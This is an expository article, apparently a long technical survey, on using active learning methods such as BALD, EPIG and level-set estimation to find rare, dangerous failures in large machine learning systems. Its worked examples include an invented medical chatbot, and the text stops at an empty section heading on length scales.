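# Active learning for finding dangerous failures in large machine learning systems

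## How active learning works, and what it takes for granted

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses the examples it will learn from. In ordinary supervised learning, people collect a large set of examples, label each one with the correct answer and train a model on the whole set. The answers are usually the expensive part. Hospitals have many X-rays, for example, but a radiologist has to examine each one to determine what it shows. The aim of active learning is to use fewer answers by paying only for the ones that will improve the model most.

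The same idea applies to testing. A large machine learning system, such as a chatbot or the vision system of a car, accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, and running and judging each test takes time and money. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) point out that engineers train and test these systems on specific cases, which is weak evidence that the cases cover everything. In one of their examples, a driving system has to recognise a stop sign that is tilted, half hidden or shown on an LED panel, and ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down or that is printed on a shirt someone is wearing. A mistake on any of these can kill, but a random sample of road scenes will contain very few of them, so a tester who wants to find the mistakes before release has reason to choose the tests rather than sample them at random.

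### The loop and its two uses

Active learning has a small vocabulary. A candidate is an input that somebody could label or test next, and a fixed collection of unlabelled candidates is a pool. A label is the answer that the tester buys for a candidate. Work starts from a seed set, the labelled examples in hand before selection begins, and then goes round a loop:

1. Fit a model to all the labels so far.
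2. Give every candidate a score, using a rule called the acquisition function.
3. Buy the label of the highest-scoring candidate.
4. Add that label to the data, update the model and return to step 2.

The loop stops when the budget runs out or the model is good enough. Methods differ only in the model and the acquisition function they use.

People use this loop for two different jobs. The first is choosing data to train the target system, the machine learning system whose failures the tester is looking for. In this job, the model in step 1 is the target system, and a label is the correct class of an input, such as "fracture" or "no fracture" for an X-ray. Every label is used to train the target system and may improve it.

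The other use of active learning is finding where a finished target system fails. The tester trains a second model, called a surrogate, that takes less compute to run and predicts how the target system will do on an untested input. To label an input, somebody runs the target system on it, looks at the output and records whether the system failed. These labels improve the surrogate's predictions but don't change the target system, which remains as dangerous as before until its developers act on the results.

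Papers on choosing training data often serve as evidence about finding failures, because the mathematics is nearly the same. The evidence does not always transfer. A strange, ambiguous X-ray may be excellent training data even if the target system already reads it correctly, but a tester looking for failures learns only that this case is safe.

### Where the theory came from

The theory began in statistics, where experiments were the scarce resource. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) used entropy, a measure of uncertainty from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, to measure how much an experimenter learns from an experiment. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event with a probability of 99 per cent has about 0.08 bits. Lindley valued an experiment by how much the experimenter can expect it to reduce the entropy of what is still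 unknown. He intended the measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world, not to reach a decision.

In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, MacKay (1992) applied the idea to choosing data points for a learning program. MacKay derived three criteria, one for each of three things a learner might want information about. All three assume that the hypothesis space is correct, meaning that the model can represent the true explanation. MacKay warned that this assumption "may prove to be their main weakness".

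Three years later, *Bayesian Experimental Design* (Chaloner and Verdinelli, 1995) brought the statistical side of the subject into one framework, taken from Lindley's later work. The experimenter defines a utility, a number for how good each combination of design, data and final decision would be. The best design has the highest average utility over everything the experimenter does not yet know. Information is one of several possible utilities. The choice of utility matters because the best design for estimating a model's parameters may not be the best for predicting new cases.

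The problems in that review are small by the standards of modern machine learning. In one, a laboratory gave 60 mice one of six doses of a drug, ten mice per dose, to estimate the dose that kills half of them. In another, a researcher drew 18 blood samples from horses to fit a curve with three unknown parameters. Even at this size, practice lagged behind theory. Chaloner and Verdinelli knew of only one real case study in which scientists had formally applied Bayesian ideas to an experiment's design before running it.

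One obstacle was computation, because the expected information from an experiment is hard to estimate and harder to maximise. Better methods for doing both, described by Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, have since removed much of that difficulty. But they share MacKay's concern that a method that reasons about data nobody has collected yet has to rely on a model, so its choices depend on how well that model matches the world. Where nobody can build an accurate model, they say, a simple heuristic may do better.

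### What a label is worth

Let θ stand for the unknown quantity, x for a candidate and y for its label. The posterior is the probability distribution over θ after the data seen so far, and H(θ) is its entropy. Buying the label of x would change the posterior and leave some new entropy, H(θ | y, x). The tester does not know y in advance, so the calculation averages over the possible labels, giving each one the weight that the current model assigns to it (the symbol E stands for this kind of average):

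EIG(x) = H(θ) − E_y H(θ | y, x)

This is the expected information gain of x, which equals the mutual information between the unknown quantity θ and the label y. Mutual information is symmetric, so on average, learning y reduces uncertainty about θ by as much as learning θ would reduce uncertainty about y.

θ is usually a set of model parameters, but the definition doesn't require it to be. Rainforth and colleagues list other choices, such as the position of a function's highest point or a model's predictions on future cases. The method strictly needs only a way to simulate θ and y together.

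In the simplest models, the calculation reduces to a short formula. For a linear regression with normally distributed noise of known size and a normal prior, maximising the expected information gain amounts to maximising the determinant of XᵀX + R, where the rows of X are the inputs the experimenter will measure and R encodes the experimenter's prior knowledge. Roughly, a larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible parameter values. The labels do not appear in the expression, so the experimenter can choose every measurement in advance without losing anything.

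Most models are less obliging. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, set out two difficulties with using the definition as it stands. Entropy is hard to compute for a posterior over many parameters. And the formula needs a fresh posterior for every combination of candidate and possible label, so a pool of 10,000 candidates with yes-or-no labels would take 20,000 updates to choose a single one. Their way round both was to use the symmetry and measure the entropy of the label instead:

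BALD(x) = H(average prediction) − average H(prediction)

or, in symbols,

BALD(x) = H( E_θ p(y | x, θ) ) − E_θ H( p(y | x, θ) )

BALD stands for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. Both averages are taken over the posterior for θ, and the same posterior now serves for every candidate. When the label is yes or no, the entropies need only the formula h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The method also works with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every input. The original definition fails for a Gaussian process because the model has infinitely many parameters.

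A case with two hypotheses shows what the subtraction does. Suppose a tester considers two hypotheses about a chatbot equally probable. Under hypothesis A the chatbot fails on a certain input with probability 0.9, and under hypothesis B with probability 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Taken separately, each hypothesis makes a fairly confident prediction, with an entropy of h(0.9) = h(0.1) = 0.469 bits. So

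BALD = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

The original definition gives the same number. Before the test, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule raises the probability of A to 0.9 if the chatbot fails, and the probability of B to 0.9 if it does not. Either result leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so the test removes 0.531 bits.

Now take another input, on which both hypotheses put the probability of failure at 0.5. The average prediction is again 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each hypothesis's own prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so BALD is zero. Testing this input would not help determine which hypothesis is right, because both predict the same probability. An acquisition function that picked the input with the most uncertain average prediction would rate the two inputs equally. Houlsby and colleagues note that such rules can repeatedly choose inputs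 from the noisiest part of the data, and that the second term in BALD prevents this.

BALD picks one label at a time. Finding the best whole set of labels is NP-hard, so an exact solution is impractical for large problems, but Houlsby and colleagues cite earlier proofs that picking labels one by one can come close to the best plan. The criterion also does not account for the task or the inputs on which the model will later run. This is convenient when the task is still undecided, but it is a weakness when the task is to find failures.

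### A case where everything works

*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) opens with the standard example of active learning succeeding. Points lie on a line, with every point below some position w in one class and every point from w upwards in the other, and w is the only unknown. In a failure search, the line could be the darkness of a picture, from 0 to 1, and the system could be an image classifier that works in good light and fails on every picture darker than a certain level. The tester wants to find that level to within 0.001.

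Suppose first that the tester chooses pictures at random. After n labels, the nearest labelled picture on each side of w lies about 1/n away on average. Getting that distance down to 0.001 takes about 1,000 labels.

A tester who chooses which pictures to have labelled can start with one of darkness 0.5. If the classifier fails on it, w lies in the lower half of the line, and if not, in the upper half. The tester then gets a label for a picture in the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Each label halves the interval, so after ten labels its length is 1/1,024, just under 0.001. In Dasgupta's version, the tester searches within a pool of unlabelled points, about 1/ε of them for an error of ε. The tester therefore still needs about 1,000 pictures for an error of 0.001, but only ten of them need labels. This advantage grows quickly as the required accuracy increases.

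| Error allowed | Labels when choosing | Labels at random (about) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 20 | 1,000,000 |

Expected information gain explains the pattern. Each position still possible for w determines whether the middle picture will fail, and half of them imply that it will. The average prediction therefore has an entropy of 1 bit and the separate predictions have none, so BALD is 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no label can yield. Locating w in one of 1,000 equal slots takes log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 9.97, so no method can guarantee an answer with fewer than ten labels. Random labels are informative at first, but once the tester has narrowed w down to a hundredth of the line, about 99 in 100 random pictures fall outside that stretch, where the verdict is already certain and the gain is zero.

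Most of the gain here comes from using earlier verdicts to choose the next picture. Ten evenly spaced pictures, all chosen before the first verdict came in, would leave an interval of 1/11, or about 0.09. In the linear regression above, by contrast, waiting for results brought no benefit. How much active learning can save depends heavily on the shape of the problem. In Dasgupta's next example, one class may occupy only a thin slice of the inputs, and choosing which inputs to label can be no better than picking them at random.

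### Dangerous failures, and three things a tester might want

The darkness example treated every failure alike. Real failures differ enormously in what they cost. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, takes its illustration from medicine: at one end of the scale a typing error in a patient's discharge note, at the other a recommendation to take a hundred times the right dose. Let f(x) be the severity of what the target system does on input x, on whatever scale the tester has adopted. A dangerous failure is an output whose severity is at or above a set threshold τ:

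f(x) ≥ τ

The threshold τ is a level of harm, whereas w above was a position among the inputs. People have to choose τ themselves, since it can't be learned from any number of labels. The definition refers to single outputs because in some settings one output is enough to cause the harm. For the same reason, UK AISI argues that evidence about average behaviour gives little assurance where an attacker can push a system into a rare and unsafe state.

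A tester might pursue three separate goals. Suppose a pool holds a million questions to a medical chatbot and the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 100 of them. The prevalence, the share of candidates on which the target system fails, is then 0.01 per cent.

One goal is a better model, which could mean a surrogate with high average accuracy or a safer chatbot. High average accuracy is easy to achieve but doesn't ensure that the surrogate can find failures, since one that predicts "safe" for every question is right 99.99 per cent of the time and never finds any. To make the chatbot safer, the tester needs labels that change its behaviour after retraining, which are not necessarily the most alarming ones.

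Another goal is to produce a list of failures. Success then means finding as many different dangerous answers as possible within a given budget, and average accuracy hardly matters. A forty-first answer containing the same overdose adds very little, but the first dangerous answer of a new kind might be enough to hold back a release.

The tester may instead want a failure rate, and a search that is good at finding failures can give a very misleading one. Suppose the search tests 1,000 questions and finds 60 of the 100 failures in the pool. The failure rate among the tested questions is 6 per cent, which is 600 times the true prevalence, because the search selected questions that were likely to fail. To recover the prevalence, the tester has to know how likely each question was to be selected. Even the prevalence may be the wrong number, because patients do not ask the questions in the pool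 equally often. The public experiences the failure rate in use, which is the share of real uses that end in a failure. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* describes a harder version of the problem, taken from work by Wu and Hilton, which is to estimate the probability of a harmful output when that probability is too small for random sampling to detect.

An acquisition function that works well for one of these goals can work badly for another, so a claim that a method "works" means little unless we know which goal it was tested on.

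### What the theory assumed

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the long-run risks of AI, considered what active learning could contribute to safety. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) wanted systems that would recognise when their training data had left a question open and refer it to a person. They illustrate the difficulty with an old parable in which the US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network performs suspiciously well because all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and it has learned to tell bright pictures from dull ones.

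An active learning program would keep a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far, among them "dull pictures show American tanks" and "pictures with this shape of turret show American tanks". These two hypotheses classify a picture of an American tank on a sunny day differently, so the program selects such a picture for a person to label, and the label rules out the brightness hypothesis. This works only if the program can represent both hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues make the same point about Bayesian methods, which can represent uncertainty about the effect of light only if they include a variable for it. They consider the right variables quite difficult to find in practice.

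They note that the theory of active learning usually assumed either a very simple class of hypotheses, or test examples that are independent of one another and come from a distribution the learner can already sample from during training. They call both assumptions "far too strong" for general use, where the set of possible hypotheses is rich and the world almost certainly contains regularities missing from the training data. Using the system can also change the data. Once the Soviets learn that the detector exists, they may disguise their tanks, as spammers already rewrite their messages to get past filters, and then the guarantees no longer hold.

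A talk on the same research agenda, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, shows how strong the guarantees can be when the assumptions hold. It describes a game called "knows what it knows" learning, in which inputs arrive one at a time and the program either answers or declares the case ambiguous and receives a label. The program loses if any answer is off by more than a set margin, and it must not declare ambiguity too often. It keeps every hypothesis that has done well so far and declares ambiguity whenever two of them differ by more than the margin. With a small finite set of hypotheses, or a linear model with few dimensions, this method wins with high probability. It also requires the true hypothesis to be in the set from the start, which is MacKay's assumption again. The talk describes this requirement as unrealistic because the real world is too large to fit inside any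 set of hypotheses a learner could hold.

How much this matters depends on what active learning is used for. Taylor and colleagues had in mind guarantees that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. A tester who only wants to find more failures per label than random testing would doesn't need a guarantee, and may do well with a model that is somewhat wrong. Their criticism is also too narrow, because it covers only the hypotheses and the test data. The loop also depends on the resources needed for scoring, the pool, the reliability of each verdict, and what happens when the labels go back into training.

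In the darkness example all of these things hold so obviously that nobody would think of writing them down. Written down, they come to eight conditions:

1. Information about the model's parameters is the information the tester wants, as it must be when the only parameter is the answer itself.
2. The tester can compute the model's uncertainty and can trust it, so that a region the model treats as settled really is settled.
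3. Scoring a candidate costs so little, compared with buying a label, that the tester can score every candidate before each choice.
4. Early labels show where to look next, as the very first one does in a binary search when it rules out half the line.
5. The candidates are there before the search begins, somebody can list them, and the dangerous failures are among them.
6. One test settles a candidate, because the target system gives the same output every time and whoever judges that output makes no mistakes.
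7. Test results carry over to use, which requires that the target system behave the same way outside the test and that the tester know how often each kind of input will occur there.
8. Each label improves the model as intended when it joins the training data, both on the candidate it belongs to and on others like it, without making the model worse elsewhere.

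## Information about a model and information about its failures

The first condition, that information about the parameters is what the tester wants, held in the darkness example because there was only one parameter to find. BALD relies on this condition in every problem, because it scores a candidate only by how much information the candidate is expected to give about the parameters.

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) argue in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* that learning about a model's parameters often doesn't improve the predictions of interest. In a linear model, learning about the parameters usually improves every prediction. But in a deep neural network, many different parameter settings can give nearly the same predictions, and a Gaussian process has, in effect, infinitely many parameters. A label can therefore provide a lot of information about parameters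 that don't affect any prediction the tester cares about.

### Unlimited information about the wrong inputs

Their proof uses a Gaussian process with one input, x. Before the tester collects any labels, the function's value at each input has a variance of 1, and its values at two inputs x and x′ have a correlation of exp(−(x − x′)²), which is close to zero once the inputs are more than about 3 apart. Each label equals the function's value plus noise with a variance of 1. The tester wants to predict the function between 0 and 1, but collects M labels at the inputs M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M².

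When M is large, these inputs are so far apart that each label is almost independent of the others. Each label has a variance of 2, of which 1 is noise, so it gives ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, of information about the function. The M labels therefore give about M/2 bits, which grows without limit as M increases. But even the nearest label, at M, has a covariance of at most exp(−(M − 1)²) with the function's value at any point between 0 and 1, so the information about that interval shrinks to zero. With M = 10, the tester gains about 5 bits about the function as a whole and less than 10⁻⁷⁰ bits about its value at any point in the interval.

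Nobody would choose those inputs on purpose, but BALD does not penalize them. Before the first label, it gives every input on the line the same score of half a bit. After one label from inside the interval, the other inputs in the interval score lower, because that label also gives the model information about them, while distant inputs still score half a bit. BALD therefore selects inputs away from the region that matters as soon as the tester starts to learn about it.

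### Why a larger pool can make BALD worse

The pool limits how distant the points BALD selects can be, so Bickford Smith and colleagues varied its size. They trained a Gaussian process to sort points on a plane into two classes, starting with two labelled points from each class and stopping at 50 labels. They drew the pool and the test points from the same distribution, with most points near the centre and a few far out, and tried pools of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 points. Accuracy with BALD fell as the pool grew, and with 100,000 points BALD did far worse over 100 runs than choosing points at random.

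The distribution's formula implies that half of all points lie within about 1.1 units of the centre. The most distant point is typically about 4.6 units out in a pool of 100, and about 20 units out in a pool of 100,000. Points that far away give almost no information about the centre, where nearly all the test points are. A larger pool gives BALD more of these points to choose from, even though the distribution has not changed. This is a problem for anyone testing a large system, because the usual response to a rare failure is to collect more candidates.

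The paper cites an earlier result on real data as support. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested active learning on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. They tried eight methods, including BALD, with five models and four datasets, the largest with a pool of 900,000 questions. The methods did little or no better than random choice, and sometimes worse. Larger seed sets helped somewhat, but even with half the pool labelled at the start, no method beat random choice.

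To find out why, they trained a model on the whole pool and recorded its confidence in each correct answer throughout training. On one dataset, the model's confidence stayed low for between 25 and 30 per cent of the questions. Many of these required the model to read text in the picture ("What is the first word on the black car?") or to know something the picture did not show, such as what the symbol on a car's hood stands for. The active learning methods selected many of these low-confidence questions early on, and the models failed to learn from them.

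This supports the case against BALD only in part. Methods that ignore parameters altogether, such as picking the questions with the least confident answers, failed in the same way. The questions were also relevant, since people who use such a system may well want it to read a sign, but the models couldn't learn the skill. A tester who wants a list of failures, however, is looking for large groups of questions that a system can't answer. Finding such a group is useful to the tester, but collecting thousands of labels from it after the first few have shown what is wrong is wasteful.

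### Measuring information about predictions

The remedy that Bickford Smith and colleagues propose is to go back to Lindley's definition and change the unknown quantity. The tester first specifies a target distribution, which gives the probability of each input on which predictions will matter. Let x* be an input drawn from it and y* the label of x*, which nobody has bought. If the tester bought the label y of candidate x, the uncertainty about y* would fall from H(y* | x*) to H(y* | x*, x, y). Averaging this reduction over the possible labels y and over target inputs x* gives the expected predictive information gain:

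EPIG(x) = E_x* [ H(y* | x*) − E_y H(y* | x*, x, y) ]

EPIG is the average mutual information between the candidate's label and the label of a random target input. It is zero if the two labels are independent, however much the candidate's label would reveal about the parameters. It never exceeds BALD, because a label can inform the model's predictions only through what it reveals about the parameters. In the talk *Intelligent data acquisition using Bayesian principles*, Bickford Smith (2026) describes EPIG as a "filtered" version of BALD.

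As with BALD, nobody has to retrain the model for each possible label. The program draws K sets of parameters from the posterior and M inputs from the target distribution. For each target input, it multiplies the probability of y by the probability of y* under each set of parameters and averages the products, which gives the joint probability of the two labels. The mutual information follows from that:

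I(y; y*) = Σ p(y, y*) log₂ [ p(y, y*) / (p(y) p(y*)) ]

The sum runs over every pair of labels, and averaging it over the M target inputs gives the estimate of EPIG. For classification, the computation grows with M × K, whereas for BALD it grows only with K.

The earlier pair of hypotheses about a chatbot, for which BALD was 0.531 bits, shows the difference. Suppose they predict failure with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on both the candidate and a target input. The verdicts on the two inputs then agree with probability 0.82, and their mutual information is 1 − h(0.82), or 0.32 bits. On another target input, both hypotheses predict failure with probability 0.02, so learning which is right would not change the prediction, and the mutual information is zero. If the target distribution is split equally between these two kinds of input, EPIG is the average, 0.16 bits.

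The tester also needs a source of target inputs. The best source is a sample of real uses, even if nobody is allowed to label it. For example, a hospital might let a program read patients' questions but not let outside staff judge the answers. The tester could then buy labels for similar questions from a public pool. Without such a sample, the tester can draw target inputs from the pool itself. If the tester knows only how common each class should be, another method reweights the pool using the model's own predictions.

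### How much EPIG gains

Bickford Smith and colleagues compared EPIG with BALD on telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings, using two kinds of model, 300 labels and 20 repeated runs. EPIG did clearly better in some of the six combinations of dataset and model, and about as well in the others. They then tested three versions of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The first had equal numbers of every digit. In the second, five of the digits were ten times rarer in the pool than the other five, although all ten counted equally in the test. In the third, only the 1s and 7s mattered, and the other eight digits made up 80 per cent of the pool. EPIG beat both BALD and random choice on all three versions, by the widest margin on the third. It still did well when the target inputs came from the pool.

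In a newer experiment, Frey (2026, *When, Where, How*) measured the benefit of EPIG over random choice. Frey computed EPIG with a tabular foundation model, a network trained in advance on many artificial tables so that it can label the rows of a new table after reading some labelled examples. A hypothetical label can be added as one more row of input, without retraining the network. On 20 datasets, with a budget of up to 100 labels, EPIG's final scores averaged 0.578, compared with 0.536 for random choice, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. EPIG needed a median of 63 per cent of the labels to match the final quality of random choice.

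Much of that gain came from knowing where the target inputs were. Frey also tried a simple rule that finds the target inputs with the least certain predictions and labels the pool's nearest neighbour to each. It did about as well as EPIG in an eighth of the time. For roughly the first 50 labels, both did worse than a rule that spreads labels over varied inputs, because the network had been trained on too few labels for its uncertainty to be a good guide. EPIG's advantage is also less clear where one class is much rarer than the other. It beat random choice on two of the three datasets that Frey names as strongly imbalanced and lost on the third, and it did not come first among the ten rules on any of them. Dangerous failures are usually much rarer than the minority classes in datasets like these.

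### Rare failures have little weight in an average

EPIG corrects BALD's failure to prioritise the inputs that matter, but only when those inputs are common. A yes-or-no verdict has at most 1 bit of uncertainty. If the questions that lead to dangerous answers make up 0.01 per cent of the target distribution, a label that removed all uncertainty about them would add at most 0.0001 bits to the average. A label that removed just 0.01 bits of uncertainty about each of a tenth of ordinary questions would add 0.001 bits, ten times as much. Entropy also doesn't measure harm, so uncertainty about whether a discharge note contains a typing error counts as much as uncertainty about whether it contains a fatal dose.

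A tester can change the target distribution so that dangerous cases count for more. The reweighting method for known class frequencies can do this, for example by setting the share of dangerous inputs to half, but it concentrates the search on the kinds of failure that the surrogate already predicts. Suppose the surrogate's estimate of the prevalence of dangerous inputs is 0.01 per cent. A question with a predicted failure probability of 1 then gets 5,000 times its original weight, while a dangerous question with only average predicted risk keeps its original weight.

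The other option is to change the loss, which measures how bad each prediction error is. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth, 2026) derives a weighted form of EPIG in which errors about some outcomes count more than errors about others, and a similar criterion for numerical predictions that uses variance instead of entropy. The paper tests the numerical version on an artificial curve, with weights that grow exponentially with the height of the curve. After 25 acquired labels, the weighted criterion gave a weighted error of 72, compared with 107 for the unweighted one and 343 for random choice. Its ordinary squared error was 1.59, worse than both the unweighted criterion (0.34) and random choice (0.92). So a surrogate can become much better at predicting severe outcomes but worse overall, which suits a tester looking for dangerous failures but not one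 who wants high average accuracy.

Huang and colleagues also show that weighting outcomes shifts the target distribution towards inputs for which the model predicts a heavily weighted outcome. Weighting outcomes therefore has the same weakness as reweighting by class. If the surrogate confidently predicts that a region is safe, the weights add almost nothing there.

### Looking for the region above the threshold

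Level-set estimation starts from the threshold instead of averaging over real uses. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos et al., 2013) considers how to decide where a function that takes substantial resources to evaluate lies above or below a given level. If the function is severity and the level is τ, the region above τ is the set of dangerous failures.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives each input x a predicted severity μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). As *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) describes the method, the program puts a confidence interval around each prediction and sorts the inputs into those above the level, those below it and those it can't yet decide. Further tests go to the undecided inputs. A simple version, the straddle rule, scores each candidate by

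straddle(x) = 1.96 σ(x) − |μ(x) − τ|

The score is high when a prediction is uncertain and close to the threshold. It is negative when the threshold lies outside the surrogate's 95 per cent interval. *Learning compositional models of robot skills for task and motion planning*, a 2020 paper, uses the rule to learn when a robot's actions will succeed. It distinguishes finding where a function crosses the threshold from learning the function everywhere and from finding its highest point. A tester who looked only for the worst answer could find it without learning how many other questions lead to dangerous answers.

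At the end, the program reports the region it has found, which in *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes* (2018) is every input whose probability of exceeding the threshold is greater than a chosen tolerance δ. A low δ makes sense for dangerous failures, because it keeps an input on the list until the surrogate assigns it only a small probability of exceeding the threshold. The method also does not require a graded severity. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham et al., 2022) works out the calculations for tests that return only yes or no.

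Level-set estimation doesn't account for how often people will use each input, and it treats an answer just above the threshold the same as a catastrophic one. Like BALD and EPIG, it can only be as good as the surrogate's uncertainty estimates.

### Four questions to a medical chatbot

A small invented pool shows how far apart these criteria can be. A tester grades a medical chatbot's answers for severity and sets the threshold τ at 8. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, and the grader's noise has a variance of 1. The pool has four candidates:

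- a string of random symbols that no patient would type
- a common question about a cold remedy
- a question about a child's dose of an unusual drug
- a reworded version of a question that has already produced an overdose

For simplicity, suppose that each candidate represents a group of similar questions with the same true severity, and that a label from one group gives no information about the others. If v is the surrogate's variance for a group, BALD is ½ log₂(1 + v). EPIG is the group's share of real questions times −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), where ρ = v/(1 + v) is the correlation between two labels from the group.

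| Candidate | Share of real questions | Predicted severity | Variance v | BALD (bits) | EPIG (bits) | Straddle score | Probability of severity 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random symbols | 0% | 2 | 15 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.6 | 6% |
| Cold remedy | 99.8% | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.207 | −4.0 | almost 0 |
| Child's dose | 0.1% | 7 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.0006 | 2.4 | 28% |
| Reworded overdose | 0.1% | 9.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.00003 | −0.5 | 99.9% |

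BALD picks the random symbols, because the surrogate has the least information about them. EPIG picks the cold remedy, because almost every patient asks something like it. The straddle rule picks the child's dose, and a rule that looks for the most probable failure picks the reworded overdose. The reworded overdose will almost certainly produce a failure, but one that the tester has already found in another form. The child's dose is the best choice for a tester who wants to find new kinds of dangerous answer.

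EPIG would eventually pick the question about the child's dose. If the pool contains plenty of questions about cold remedies, each label makes the next one less informative, and after 33 of them the child's dose has the higher score. If only one real question in a million were about such a dose, it would take about 1,100 labels. A real chatbot gets thousands of kinds of ordinary question instead of one, so EPIG would need many more labels. To make EPIG pick the child's dose first, the tester would have to raise such questions from 0.1 per cent of the target distribution to about 26 per cent.

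The BALD and EPIG columns do not depend on the predicted severities. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that in standard Gaussian process regression, the entropy that remains after a label does not depend on the label's value. Swapping the predicted severities of the cold remedy and the child's dose would therefore leave both scores unchanged. As long as the model's correlation and noise settings stay fixed, neither criterion would give a region higher scores because the tester had just found several near-fatal answers there. Surrogates that predict a yes-or-no verdict are an exception, because the verdict's entropy depends on the predicted probability of failure.

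### Would it be enough to filter the pool first?

In the example, BALD does badly because of the random symbols in the pool, and the tester could simply remove them. BALD would then pick the child's dose, which is a better choice than EPIG's. Karamcheti and colleagues also found that filtering can help. When they removed half of the pool, mostly questions that the models could not learn, active learning needed only a half to a third as many labels as random choice. Removing a quarter helped less, and removing a tenth helped less still.

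But they identified those questions by training on the entire labelled pool, so their filter needed all the labels that active learning is supposed to save. They present it as a way to diagnose the problem, not as a practical method. Bickford Smith and colleagues add that a tester often can't judge at the outset which inputs are relevant. An input that is improbable under the target distribution may still share important features with common inputs, and its label would then help predict theirs. With high-dimensional inputs such as images, unusual examples are also surprisingly hard to detect from their estimated probability alone.

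Improving the model may be a better way to deal with junk in the pool. In the later work that Bickford Smith's talk covers, a network first learns from unlabelled images to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. Only a small model that takes the embeddings as input learns from the labels. With this setup, both BALD and EPIG did much better than random choice on pools full of irrelevant classes. On clean handwritten digits, however, BALD convincingly beat random choice in only two of four configurations, while EPIG's advantage was more consistent. Good embeddings therefore weaken the case against using BALD on messy pools, but they don't remove it.

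Filtering can also remove inputs that would reveal dangerous failures. A filter that kept only the most common 99 per cent of patients' questions would delete the question about the child's dose along with the random symbols. The symbols may be worth keeping too, because someone trying to break the chatbot's safeguards might type them even though no patient would. A filter based on ordinary use would remove them before anyone had tested how the chatbot responds.

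## Measuring uncertainty in high-dimensional models

BALD, EPIG and the straddle rule all start from the model's uncertainty. The second condition is that the tester can compute this uncertainty and trust it. In the darkness example the tester could do both, because the uncertainty was the stretch of the line that could still contain w, and w always lay inside it.

Large systems break this condition in two ways, both described as "high-dimensional". A candidate may have many input dimensions, meaning that it takes many numbers to describe it. A small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes 150,528. This makes it hard for the tester to learn anything about the remaining candidates from a few labels. The model may also have many parameters, and a neural network can have billions of them even if its input is a single number. With so many parameters, the exact posterior is impossible to compute,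 so the tester has to use a substitute.

### Why distances become nearly equal

Suppose every input dimension runs from 0 to 1 and a tester wants a grid with a spacing of 0.1, or ten points along each dimension. In 2 dimensions the grid has 100 points. In 20 dimensions it has 10²⁰, and a tester who ran a billion tests a second would need about 3,200 years to finish. Any set of labels that a tester could realistically collect would therefore cover very little of the space.

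Another problem is that in high dimensions, a candidate's nearest labelled neighbour is hardly nearer than any other labelled point. The squared distance between two points drawn uniformly from a unit cube is a sum with one term for each dimension. Each term averages 1/6, so the typical distance in D dimensions is √(D/6). The standard deviation of the distance stays near 0.24 however many dimensions there are, because large and small terms largely cancel out. In 1,000 dimensions the typical distance is 12.9, so nearly all pairs of points are within a few per cent of the same distance apart.

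This matters for a Gaussian process because the model uses distance to determine how much the label at one input affects its prediction at another. A common choice sets the correlation between two inputs at distance d to exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which the function changes noticeably. The table gives the correlation between two points at the typical distance, first for a length scale fixed at 0.5 and then for one that grows with √D.

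| Input dimensions | Typical distance | Correlation, ℓ = 0.5 | Correlation, ℓ growing with √D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 24 | 2.0 | 0.0003 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.14 |
| 6,392 | 32.6 | about 10⁻⁹²⁵ | 0.14 |

In *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) measured the effect with the length scale fixed at 0.5. In 24 dimensions, the model treated even 5,000 evenly spread points as independent of one another. A label then affects predictions only in its immediate neighbourhood. Everywhere else, the predicted severity μ(x) and the standard deviation σ(x) keep the values they had before the search began, so BALD and the straddle rule each give all distant candidates the same score. The surrogate's uncertainty about those candidates is justified, since it has no information about them, but it gives the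 tester no reason to prefer one to another.

### The length-scale argument

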